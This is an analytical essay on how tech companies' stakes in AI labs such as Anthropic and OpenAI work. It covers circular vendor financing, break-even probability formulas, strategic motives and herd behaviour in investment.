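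The fall in sales hurt Lucent more than the bad loans did. Its annual sales fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002, a drop about twice as large as everything it had promised to lend. Not all of the lost sales had depended on its loans, but phone companies across the industry had been buying for growth that never came. Net exposure leaves out this loss because it measures only what a supplier has put in. A company that has built factories or data centres for demand that then disappears will lose much more than its stake in one customer.

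Amazon, Google and Microsoft mainly bought shares or notes that convert into shares, so they gain if the lab does well, whereas Lucent could earn only interest and sales revenue. The three companies' customers are also financially stronger. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third, while Winstar never made a profit.

The closer parallel to Lucent is Broadcom, which designs AI chips. Anthropic has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, and Broadcom has agreed to lend it money to pay the rent. The loans can reach $42 billion at 9% interest, which accumulates instead of being due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a dollar that Anthropic borrows and leaves unpaid for five years becomes a debt of $1.54. Like Lucent, Broadcom can be paid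 for its equipment with money it has lent the customer. Anthropic, however, had more than $130 billion in the bank.

### Whose demand is it?

Critics of these deals think that suppliers are paying for their own growth, and that the market mistakes the resulting sales for demand. Their best evidence is how concentrated the sales are. Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft's AI sales were about $34 billion in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI provided about 70% of them and everyone else about $10 billion. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, cites analysts' estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for more than 70% of AI revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If two customers buy most of the product, and both depend on their suppliers for cash, a rise in AI revenue is weak evidence of how many businesses want AI.

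The defence of these investments is that investing in a customer is normal and that the customer's own customers are real. The second claim is strong for Anthropic, which had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion, according to prospectus figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had therefore used less than $10 billion of its investors' money, net, in its whole history. Anthropic has mostly paid Amazon and Google with money from people who use Claude. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own products, so part of the revenue may still be circular.

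This defense is weaker for OpenAI, because investors have to cover its large cash shortfall and several of them are also its suppliers. The critics' description fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic, though OpenAI also has substantial revenue of its own.

Anthropic's position could also change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it has to grow by half to cover those five deals, before Anthropic pays any staff. That is plausible, since revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. But computing costs grew by 77% in the same quarter and reached 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. If that continues, Anthropic will have to start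 spending the money it raised, and more of what it pays the cloud companies will come from investors.

Real demand and circular financing can exist together, so an estimate of expected returns should depend on how much of a lab's spending would continue if its suppliers stopped investing. In 2026, nearly all of Anthropic's spending would continue, for now, but considerably less of OpenAI's would unless other investors replaced the suppliers.

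### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia's money usually returns less directly. When Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported. Up to a gigawatt of that computing was to run on Nvidia's systems. A dollar from Nvidia can therefore go to Anthropic as investment, to Microsoft as rent and back to Nvidia as payment for chips.

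Only part of each dollar Nvidia invests comes back to it, because Microsoft also has to pay for buildings and power and wants a profit. Suppose 50 cents comes back to Nvidia, and it keeps 70% of that after making the chips, which is close to its usual gross margin. It earns 35 cents, so each dollar it invested has cost it 65 cents. That 35% discount is bigger than the 30% in the Amazon example, even though only half the money came back.

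A chip seller is also better protected than a cloud provider when a lab fails. Once Microsoft has bought the chips, it has to find another use for them if the lab fails, so the last term in Nvidia's formula is close to zero. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's data centre leases have the opposite effect, because they could make its exposure to OpenAI several times larger than its $30 billion of shares. An analyst who counted only the shares and the chip sales would make the correction in the wrong direction.

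Nvidia bought shares at Anthropic's November listing, which is hard to reconcile with reports in autumn 2026 of a general retreat from investing in its customers. Other suppliers also bought shares, including the chip designers AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures most of the industry's advanced chips. AMD had already agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply computing worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

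A narrower version of the reports may still be right. Nvidia's abandoned plan to pay OpenAI in instalments was its most circular proposal, since every payment would have followed an installation of Nvidia chips. When Nvidia buys shares outright, the lab can spend the money elsewhere, including on Google's or Amazon's chips. If Nvidia now mostly invests this way, less of its money is certain to return as sales.

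## Working out the chance of success a price implies

Paying $1 billion for a chance at $20 billion can make sense even if the investor expects the lab to fail. If the chance of success is 10%, the investment is worth $2 billion on average, twice its cost. News reports usually give the price of a stake but not what the investor stood to gain, so readers tend to take a big payment as a sign of confidence. They can avoid this mistake by calculating the break-even probability, the lowest chance of success at which an investment is worth its cost.

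### The formula

Suppose an investor pays a sum I today. After T years it receives either X or nothing, and the chance of receiving X is p. On average it gets p × X. It could instead have put the money into something else that earned a yearly return r, and I would then have grown to I(1 + r)^T. The bet is worth making only if p × X is at least that large, so the lowest acceptable p is:

**p = I(1 + r)^T / X**

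In 2019 Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI for a payoff of at most $20 billion. If Microsoft didn't mind waiting (r = 0), it needed a 5% chance of success to break even. If it expected to wait ten years and could have earned 15% a year elsewhere, its $1 billion would have grown to about $4.05 billion, so it needed about a 20% chance.

The investment, I, should be the money at risk after correcting for conditional promises and for profit on the lab's cloud spending. If half of an investment comes back as profit on that spending, the break-even probability halves. The rate r should be what the investor could earn on other investments with similar risks. Venture capitalists often aim for 30% a year or more on each company because they expect most of their companies to fail. Using a rate like that here would count the chance of failure twice, once in r and once in p.

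The break-even probability is a lower bound on the investor's own estimate of the chance of success. If it is 5%, the investor may have thought the chance was 6% or 90%. The investor's estimate could be below 5% only if the investor gains something the formula leaves out, such as a strategic advantage or a smaller payoff from partial success.

### Checking Microsoft's payoffs

The payoffs have a ceiling because OpenAI used to limit what its investors could earn. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first backers' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap.

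The caps on Microsoft's returns became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers put the caps at 20 times the amount Microsoft invested in 2019 and six times each of its investments in 2021 and 2023.

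| Investment | Sum | Cap | Break-even, ignoring the wait | Break-even at 15% a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1bn | $20bn | 5% | 20% |
| 2021 | $2bn | $12bn | 17% | 67% |
| 2023 | $10bn | $60bn | 17% | 67% |
| All three | $13bn | $92bn | 14% | 57% |

The payoff figures in the table are fairly reliable. Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Microsoft look greedy, but the caps add up to exactly the $92 billion in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the memo's figures on the witness stand, GeekWire reported.

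A reader can easily pick the wrong payoff, though. A heading in Heath's column gives the cap on the first $1 billion as $500 billion, but the passage beneath it shows that this figure was the limit on returns in a plan a Microsoft executive described to Nadella in late 2018, before the two companies had a deal. Using $500 billion would put the break-even probability at 0.2%, 25 times too low.

The $92 billion was a ceiling on Microsoft's return, not a forecast, although press reports described it as a return that Microsoft "targeted", as in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The contract called it the "target redemption amount", meaning the amount at which OpenAI would have finished paying Microsoft. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella answered that Molo should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'",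 according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella was defending his company and had reason to stress the risk. But a law professor who testified for Musk's side calculated that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors their targets, which was 2,750 times the $100 million revenue goal that OpenAI had set itself for 2022.

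The bottom row of the table combines three investments that Microsoft decided on years apart, so its 57% doesn't describe a choice the company ever faced. By January 2023 Microsoft had already spent the first $3 billion, and the board was deciding only whether to spend another $10 billion. If the older stakes would have paid off anyway, the new money bought a chance at $60 billion, and the break-even probability at 15% a year over ten years was 67%. If they would have been worthless without it, the new money bought a chance at the whole $92 billion, and the break-even probability was 44%.

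GeekWire reported that Microsoft's total spending on the partnership was "upwards of $100 billion", far more than $13 billion. Using $100 billion for I would give a break-even probability of 109% even with no interest. A probability can't exceed 100%, so Microsoft can't have spent the whole sum for the capped payoff alone.

### Why the answer moves so much

Interest compounds, so small changes in r and T have large effects on the result. These are the break-even probabilities for $13 billion against $92 billion:

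| Required yearly return | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 37% | 59% |
| 15% | 28% | 57% | 115% |
| 25% | 43% | 132% | 402% |

Outsiders don't know what return Microsoft required or when it expected to be paid, so the same deal can support opposite conclusions. Someone who wants to show that Microsoft was confident can assume a 15% required return and a ten-year wait, while someone who wants to show that it took a long shot can ignore interest and get a break-even chance of 14%. A break-even figure published without its r and T is therefore close to useless. If the figure exceeds 100%, an investor that went ahead must have expected the money sooner, accepted a lower return or wanted something else from the deal.

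T ends when the investor can take cash out, which may be well after the lab lists on a stock exchange. Amazon can't sell some of its Anthropic shares for up to a year after the November listing, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*.

Microsoft's $92 billion target was also set to grow. Luciano-Adams reported that under the 2023 terms it rose by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, fast enough to double in less than four years. Waiting normally raises the break-even probability, but from 2025 each extra year would have lowered it, because the payoff would have grown faster than the 15% a year that Microsoft could have earned elsewhere in the example.

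If OpenAI had paid in early 2033, ten years after the deal, eight 20% increases would have raised the target to about $396 billion and cut the break-even probability from 57% to 13%. Musk's lawyers described the increase as applying only to the $60 billion cap on the 2023 money, which would make the probability about 18%.

The 13% chance applies to a much larger success than the 57% chance, so the lower figure is not necessarily easier to believe. Musk's lawyers put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits at 49%. If the payments had come only from that share, OpenAI would have needed about $800 billion of profit to pay Microsoft $396 billion, and about $188 billion to pay it $92 billion.

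The all-or-nothing assumption matters as much as the interest rate. Suppose Microsoft thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would become a decent software business and pay Microsoft $30 billion. Ignoring interest, that possibility is worth $9 billion on average, so the chance of the full $92 billion has to cover only the other $4 billion of its investment. The break-even probability of full success falls from 14% to about 4%. Investors in a lab that already has customers can reasonably expect a return somewhere between zero and the maximum, so the simple formula overstates how likely they had to think a spectacular result was.

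### Outcomes above a cap

Fortune (2023) explained that OpenAI justified capping investors' returns on the premise that if it built AGI, it would be the most valuable company on the planet "by some order of magnitude". Because of the caps, Microsoft's early investments can't show that Microsoft believed this too, though people sometimes cite them as a sign that it did.

Two executives considering the 2019 deal might both give OpenAI a 25% chance of success, with one taking success to mean a value of $500 billion and the other $20 trillion. If either value would be enough to pay Microsoft its full $20 billion, both executives would value the stake at $5 billion before interest and vote to spend $1 billion on it. We couldn't tell from their votes which value each had in mind, because the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps.

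The size of a cap might still be weak evidence. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that Microsoft's cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining. She may have thought bigger outcomes too unlikely to bargain over. But GeekWire also reported that she expected Microsoft's main gain to be cloud revenue, which had no cap, and that would explain her comment equally well. The growing cap of 2023 is slight evidence that Microsoft took bigger outcomes seriously, since an investor benefits from a higher ceiling only if payments might reach it. But without knowing what Microsoft gave up to get that term, if anything, it is hard to say how much Microsoft cared about it.

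The 2025 restructuring replaced the capped payments with ordinary shares. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion that October, according to the Miami Herald, so outcomes above the original $92 billion cap were worth considering.

Caps do help an analyst by fixing the largest possible X. Without one, the same price fits many pairs of beliefs about the chance of success and the payoff. Suppose OpenAI either succeeds or becomes worthless. Ignoring interest and later share issues, the investors who valued it at $852 billion in March 2026 would break even with a 43% chance that it becomes worth $2 trillion, or an 8.5% chance that it becomes worth $10 trillion. The first outcome would make OpenAI about as valuable as today's largest technology firms, while no company has ever reached the second. An analyst needs evidence other than the price to tell which bet the investors made.

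New shares also reduce an existing investor's payoff. If a lab issues enough stock to shrink a 5% stake to 4%, the payoff at any given sale price falls by a fifth, and the break-even probability of success rises by a quarter.

### Amazon's early notes

An early investor can break even with only a small chance of success. Amazon could exchange its early notes for Anthropic shares at about $2.09 and $5.05 each. If a lender would end up with either shares at the $83 listing price or nothing, the chance of success needed to break even, ignoring interest, was 2.5% at $2.09 and 6.1% at $5.05. If the lender required 15% a year, and waited three years for the first notes and two for the second, those chances rise to only 3.8% and 8%.

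Even these are too high, because a lender usually gets something back when a borrower fails. If R is the amount it would recover, the formula becomes:

**p = (I(1 + r)^T − R) / (X − R)**

If Amazon expected to recover 30% of its investment if Anthropic failed, its break-even probabilities before interest would drop to 1.8% and 4.3%. The same adjustment applies to the preferred shares that investors usually receive in private funding rounds, because holders of those shares are normally repaid before ordinary shareholders when a company is sold or wound up.

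Nobody at Amazon in 2023 could have known the $83 price. Amazon may have had in mind a 20% chance of a fivefold gain, which also breaks even. The calculation shows only that Amazon could have thought success as large as Anthropic's very unlikely and still have been right to lend.

Amazon's later investments in Anthropic needed a higher chance of success to break even than its early ones, and an average hides the difference. NDTV Profit's *$308 Billion* values Amazon's shares at $159 billion, about nine times the $18 billion it invested, which would give a break-even probability of 11%. Including the notes Amazon has not yet exchanged for shares, Asianet Newsable puts its holding at 3.48 billion shares, worth about $289 billion at $83 each, which lowers the break-even probability to 6%. But Amazon invested $10 billion of the $18 billion in spring 2026, when Anthropic was already a large business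 and its shares cost many times more than in 2023, so 6% is too high for the first notes and too low for the latest purchase.

### Small stakes as options

A first investment can also be worth making for what it allows the investor to do next. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion for a project that will pay the investor $60 billion if it works, and the investor estimates a 10% chance of success. The expected payoff is $6 billion, so the investor should refuse.

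Now suppose the lab offers a trial. For $1 billion, the investor can watch the early work for two years and then decide whether to put in the $10 billion on the same terms. It thinks the early work has a one-in-five chance of going well, which would raise the project's chance of success to 50%, and that otherwise the project is hopeless. If the work goes well, investing the $10 billion brings an average payoff of $30 billion, a gain of $20 billion. A one-in-five chance of that gain is worth $4 billion, four times the price of the trial.

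The overall chance of success is still 10%, but the investor can now learn more before spending the $10 billion. In this example the trial would break even at an overall chance of only 2.5%, even if the first $1 billion bought no shares. A first stake is therefore weaker evidence of belief when it comes with a right to invest more.

Microsoft's first investment was similar in some ways. The 2019 deal was for $1 billion with an option for a second, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion but started with half, in the hope that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize", according to a filing Heath quotes. In 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees they had to reach the $100 million revenue goal to justify Microsoft's next investment. Microsoft got information between payments, but it paid a higher price for waiting. Each dollar of its maximum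 payoff cost 5 cents in 2019 and about 17 cents in 2021 and 2023.

Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 is much better evidence of what Microsoft believed than its $1 billion investment in 2019. The later investment was ten times larger, had worse payoff terms, and came after Microsoft had seen several years of OpenAI's work, including the launch of ChatGPT.

If the lab holds the option to draw the money, as Anthropic does with much of what Amazon agreed to provide in April 2026, the investor can't wait for good news before paying.

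### The size of the investor

Microsoft was worth about $1 trillion in 2019, so its $1 billion investment in OpenAI was roughly 0.1% of its value. Losing it would have been embarrassing but harmless. When a stake is that small, it makes sense to invest as soon as the chance of success passes the break-even point. An investor risking a large part of its wealth should want better odds, because it may not be able to recover from the loss.

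The Kelly criterion, which some gamblers and fund managers use to decide how much to bet, makes this precise. It gives the fraction of wealth to bet for the fastest growth over many bets. For an all-or-nothing bet with break-even probability b and chance of success p, the fraction is (p − b) / (1 − b). With b at 5%, a bettor who followed the rule and thought OpenAI had a 10% chance would stake 5.3% of its wealth, which for Microsoft was about $53 billion. One who staked 0.1% would have thought the chance was about 5.1%.

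Microsoft didn't necessarily believe the chance was 5.1%. OpenAI could not have used $53 billion in 2019, and Microsoft held money back partly to put pressure on OpenAI. But the size of the investment adds almost nothing to the evidence from the price. The $1 billion looked enormous to the public mainly because most people don't compare it with the value of Microsoft, which was worth a thousand times as much.

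The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla invested $50 million in OpenAI at about the same time as Microsoft. He told Fortune (2026) that it was the largest initial bet he had made in 40 years "by a factor of two". That is better evidence of personal conviction than Microsoft's $1 billion, because it departed from his long habit. But his return was capped at 100 times his money, so he needed only a 1% chance of the full payoff to break even on average, or a 4% chance for an expected return equivalent to 15% a year over ten years.

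The amount invested should be compared with the investor's size when it paid. Amazon's $18 billion, spread over about three years, is roughly one month's share of the $220 billion that Protos reports it plans to spend on long-lived assets in 2026. Protos also calculates that Amazon's whole Anthropic position is now worth 13.6% of Amazon's market value, but that figure includes gains since Amazon invested, so it overstates how much Amazon chose to risk.

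### Whose belief sets the price

A lab sells only a small part of itself in a funding round, so it needs only enough buyers for that part. Suppose six investors, each with $40 billion to spend, value a lab at $1.2 trillion, $1 trillion, $900 billion, $500 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion. If the lab wants to raise $120 billion, it can sell to the first three at $900 billion, although the six valuations average about $667 billion. If it needed $240 billion, it would need all six investors and would have to cut the price to $100 billion.

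The three sceptics don't affect the price of the smaller round. They can't easily bet against a private company, as they could by selling borrowed shares of a listed one, so they stay out. The round that OpenAI closed in March 2026 sold only about 14% of the company, so the $852 billion valuation shows that some investors with a lot of money thought the shares were worth that much, but it is weak evidence of what most investors thought.

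The keenest buyers are also the most likely to have overestimated the lab's value. If everyone's estimate contains some error, the highest estimates will tend to be too high, which economists call the winner's curse. Careful buyers allow for this by offering less than their own estimate, but it is hard to know how many do. In a 2025 deposition, a lawyer asked Altman whether OpenAI was worth at least $500 billion. He replied that this was the "willing buyer-willing seller market price", so he wouldn't argue with it, according to Heath.

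With few buyers, the price can be too low instead. Nadella testified that Microsoft took the risk when no one else was willing to sponsor OpenAI. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if he was right, the generous 2019 cap reflects how badly OpenAI needed money, and Microsoft could have put the chance of success far above the 5% break-even. People inside Microsoft also disagreed about investing. Nadella testified that Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, wanted it to build its own AI, and that he and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, drove the decision to invest, as GeekWire reported. The price therefore reflects the view of Nadella and Scott rather than one shared across the company.

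The most eager buyer may also have more to gain than the others. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI had raised when the round closed, and both expected to sell OpenAI computing or chips. If one of them thought OpenAI was worth only $700 billion, it could still expect to profit from investing at the $852 billion valuation, provided it earned enough from those sales. A pension fund with the same opinion of OpenAI would not have invested, because it had no such sales to make up the difference.

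## Allowing for strategic motives

Strategic value is what a deal is worth to the investor apart from its share of the lab's profits or sale price, such as the sales that Amazon and Nvidia expected to make to OpenAI. Analysts who ignore it will overstate the investor's confidence in the lab, but those who assume enough of it can reconcile any price with any level of confidence.

### What a stake can buy besides profit

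One benefit is a large customer that will find it hard to leave. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that it was still moving 17 months later. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*, quote Anthropic's warning that switching providers would be "costly, time-consuming". The net exposure calculation already includes the profit on a lab's current cloud contract, but a stake can bring further profit by making the lab more likely to stay when that contract ends.

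A lab can also be a major user of the investor's chips. Anthropic's engineers work with Amazon's chip designers on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's rival to Nvidia's chips. Relaying a Financial Times report from August 2026, 张 writes in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* that Amazon is using both Anthropic and OpenAI to spread Trainium. The software for programming Trainium runs only on Amazon's chips, so a lab that adopts it can't easily switch. *On the Strategic Use of Corporate Venture Financing for Securing Demand* (2002) models this motive, with a company financing a start-up partly so that the start-up will need its product.

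The investor may get models it can resell or build into its products. Amazon reportedly chose Anthropic's Claude for its new Alexa voice assistant, and Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software.

Investors can also gain technical information. According to the FTC study, one cloud provider could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology, and Nadella said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

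A company can also buy a stake to protect itself against falling behind a rival. One provider wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would "risk not participating in developing the necessary IP" (intellectual property).

Finally, a stake can keep a lab away from the investor's competitors. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for years, and the Financial Times reported that it considered legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, which suggests that it valued exclusivity. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract in April 2026, which allowed Amazon to supply OpenAI.

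### Adding strategic value to the formula

If S is the strategic value in today's money, the payoff from the shares only has to justify the rest of the investment:

**p = (I − S)(1 + r)^T / X**

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI for a payoff of at most $92 billion, so its break-even probability was 14%, ignoring interest. If $8 billion of the $13 billion paid for strategic benefits, the payoff had to cover only $5 billion, and the break-even probability was about 5%. With a required return of 15% a year for ten years, the same adjustment lowers the probability from 57% to 22%.

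Suppose Microsoft saw an 8% chance that a rival would gain exclusive access to OpenAI and cost Microsoft's own business $100 billion. Removing that risk would be worth $8 billion, even if Microsoft expected OpenAI's shares to be a poor investment. These figures are invented, but a company could arrive at similar ones by the same reasoning.

Subtracting S is correct only if the investor gets the benefit whether or not the lab succeeds. Microsoft could have kept its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had failed, but the right to resell a lab's models is worth little if nobody wants them. A benefit that depends on success should be added to the payoff instead. Doing this in the Microsoft example gives $13 billion divided by $100 billion, or 13%, barely lower than the original 14%. An analyst who has already deducted the profit on cloud spending from I shouldn't also include it in S.

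The formula can also test claims that a deal was "purely strategic". Someone who thinks Microsoft gave OpenAI only a 3% chance of paying the full $92 billion must value the strategic benefits at $10.2 billion or more, since 3% of $92 billion is about $2.8 billion. That value can be checked against what the same benefits would have cost Microsoft elsewhere. If it could have built or licensed comparable models for $4 billion, access to OpenAI's models can't have been worth more than that.

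Outsiders can roughly estimate S from Amazon's investment in OpenAI. 张 reports that by the end of July 2026 Amazon had paid the remaining $35 billion of its $50 billion, although OpenAI had neither gone public nor reached the agreed technological milestone. That is also why press reports put Amazon's stake at about 5%. Amazon could have waited until the end of 2028 and bought the same shares at the same price. At an interest rate of 4%, paying 29 months early cost it about $3.4 billion, and it also gave up the option not to buy the shares.

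Amazon presumably got something worth at least that much in return. The timing suggests it was OpenAI's renegotiated contract with Microsoft, since people familiar with the deal said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after the renegotiation. Amazon and OpenAI may also have changed other terms without disclosing them. Still, Amazon probably did not think the shares were worth far less than February's price, because it would then have been paying a great deal for a customer it already had under contract.

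### What research on corporate investors shows

Economists have studied strategic value mainly through corporate venture capital, in which established companies buy stakes in start-ups. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models a founder choosing between a strategic investor and an independent venture capitalist, who wants only a financial return. The model helps explain why strategic investors often pay more for the same shares.

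The founder's best choice of investor depends on how the start-up affects the strategic investor's existing business. If the start-up's product is a complement, which makes the investor's products more valuable, the founder should take the strategic investor's money. If it is a mild substitute, which takes some sales from the investor, the founder does better with an independent venture capitalist. If it is a strong substitute, an independent venture capitalist should lead the investment while the strategic investor takes a passive stake.

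Anthropic is a complement to Google because it rents Google's computing, and a substitute because it competes with Google's Gemini models. Its ownership resembles the arrangement Hellmann recommends for a strong substitute. Google's shares carry no votes, while venture capital firms have led many of Anthropic's funding rounds and one of them, Spark Capital, gained representation on its board, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Antitrust law could also have led to this arrangement, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Hellmann's reasoning did.

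*Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (2007) found that start-ups got higher valuations from corporate investors that competed with them. The study attributes this to moral hazard, here the danger that an investor will use its position against the start-up. If founders charge competitors more because of that danger, a high price paid by Google is weaker evidence of optimism about the start-up than the same price paid by a pension fund.

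Technology companies probably paid little or no premium for strategic benefits in Anthropic's recent share sales, because financial investors paid similar prices. Altimeter, Sequoia and other investment firms led a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion, and the technology companies that bought shares at the November listing paid the same price as the public. Strategic value may explain why Google or Nvidia wanted more Anthropic shares, but it isn't needed to explain the price. But the financial investors may have been counting on the technology companies to keep supplying Anthropic with chips and cash.

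*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compares start-ups backed by companies with those backed by independent venture capitalists. The company-backed start-ups were younger, riskier and less profitable, yet they produced more innovation, measured by patents. The result held when the researchers matched similar firms that had gone public and when they compared changes over time across all venture-backed firms. The paper suggests that corporate investors understand the technology better and tolerate failure more.

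That is some support for treating Amazon and Google as informed judges of AI labs. But patents don't necessarily lead to profits, and an investor that tolerates failure may keep paying when a financial investor would have stopped. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, argue that strategic aims can undermine an investor's commitment to cut off founders who perform poorly. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose its largest AI customer as well as the value of its stake. When Microsoft invests again, it may be protecting a customer, so the new investment is weaker evidence that OpenAI is doing well.

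Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* found that companies tend to start investing in start-ups after their own innovation declines and stop once it recovers. The cloud provider that wanted a "bridge" until its own model was competitive fits this pattern. Google fits it less well, because it kept investing in Anthropic while building leading models of its own.

### Owning shares in rival labs

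Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests they are more confident in the sector than in either lab. If a company were certain which lab would win, it would have little financial reason to buy shares in another.

Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic could be hard to justify by expected returns alone. It bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $852 billion and agreed to buy Anthropic shares at the listing price, which implies a valuation of about $1.1 trillion based on the value of Amazon's 14.6% stake. Suppose only one AI lab succeeds and is worth $2 trillion, while the rest are worth nothing. To break even, ignoring interest and strategic value, Nvidia would need a 43% chance that OpenAI wins and a 55% chance that Anthropic does. That leaves 2% for Google and everyone else, which is hard to believe.

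If the winner were worth $5 trillion, the two chances would be 17% and 22%, which a reasonable investor could believe. Otherwise, Nvidia must think that several labs can succeed at the same time, or that it will gain something besides a rise in the value of the shares.

Nvidia has a strategic reason to want several strong labs. Activant Capital's *Trillion Dollar Handshakes* (2025) argues that Nvidia finances smaller cloud companies because it can't keep gross margins above 70% if a few giant companies are its only major customers. This is an investment firm's opinion, but the same reasoning applies to AI labs. If OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, Nvidia has two more large buyers other than Google, which designs its own chips.

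Microsoft had a different reason to diversify, since it depended on OpenAI for most of its AI sales. Investing in Anthropic, which promised to buy computing power in return, reduced that dependence. Microsoft could have made the same choice even if it still thought OpenAI was the better lab.

The amounts invested don't reliably show which lab an investor prefers. Amazon has paid nearly three times as much for its OpenAI shares as for its Anthropic holding, but at the listing price the Anthropic holding was worth far more. A company that already had such a large Anthropic stake might buy OpenAI shares just to spread its risk. The Financial Times reported that Amazon also wants its cloud customers to have access to both labs' models.

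By investing in Anthropic, Google is backing a direct competitor to Gemini. If the stake is one of the hedges Siegler describes, it is quite weak protection against losing customers to Claude. If Gemini lost $100 billion of value and Anthropic gained the same amount, Google's 13.4% stake would recover only $13.4 billion. Anthropic would have to gain about $750 billion for Google to break even. The stake protects Google well only if Anthropic creates much more value than it takes from Gemini, or if Google earns enough from selling computing to Anthropic. So even a hedging motive implies that Google expects the AI market to grow a lot.

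### The arms-race argument

Companies could also invest mainly because their rivals do. Suppose two cloud providers each make a profit of $10 billion. Either can buy a stake in a lab for $4 billion, and the stake itself will never pay anything. If only one provider invests, customers who want the lab's models move to it, and $8 billion of its rival's profit moves with them. If both invest, no customers move.

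| | B invests | B doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A: $6bn, B: $6bn | A: $14bn, B: $2bn |
| **A doesn't invest** | A: $2bn, B: $14bn | A: $10bn, B: $10bn |

If B invests, A makes $6 billion by investing and $2 billion by staying out. If B stays out, A makes $14 billion by investing and $10 billion by staying out. A is better off investing either way, and so is B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both invest and make $6 billion each, although each would have made $10 billion if neither had invested.

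Some executives' public remarks fit this reasoning. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, told investors in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) quotes this remark and adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged in September 2025 that AI might be a bubble and then spent $72 billion anyway. These examples are about data centres and chips, so they are only indirect evidence about stakes in labs.

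The fact that both companies invested doesn't show whether they expected a profit from their stakes. In the example, both invest even though each stake returns nothing on average. They would also invest if each stake returned $7 billion on average, but then each would end up with $13 billion, more than the $10 billion it would make if neither invested.

Other evidence can help separate the two explanations. Altimeter and Sequoia have no cloud business to defend, so fear of losing cloud customers can't explain why they bought Anthropic shares. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, when, according to Nadella's testimony, nobody else was willing to sponsor it. That counts against a simple bidding race, though Microsoft may still have feared Google, which already owned DeepMind. Fear of rivals and hope of profit probably both played a part, and their relative importance may have changed as prices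 rose.

Even a purely defensive investment is evidence that a company thinks AI will influence its customers' choices, though it is poor evidence that the company expects the lab to be profitable. In the example, the providers invest because $8 billion of profit would otherwise move to a rival. If they thought customers didn't care about AI, they would expect no profit to move, and neither would spend $4 billion on a worthless stake.

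Managers can also copy each other to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who invest one after another while others judge their ability. Able managers tend to receive similar information, so a manager who makes an unusual choice risks looking foolish. The second manager may therefore ignore their own analysis and copy the first, since they would share the blame if the investment failed.

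If companies copy each other's investments, several investments may contain little more information than one. Suppose a company's own analysis of a lab is right 70% of the time. An outsider who starts with a 50% probability that the lab is a good investment should move to 70% after one company approves, and to about 84% after a second approves independently. If the second company only copied the first, the outsider should stay at 70%.

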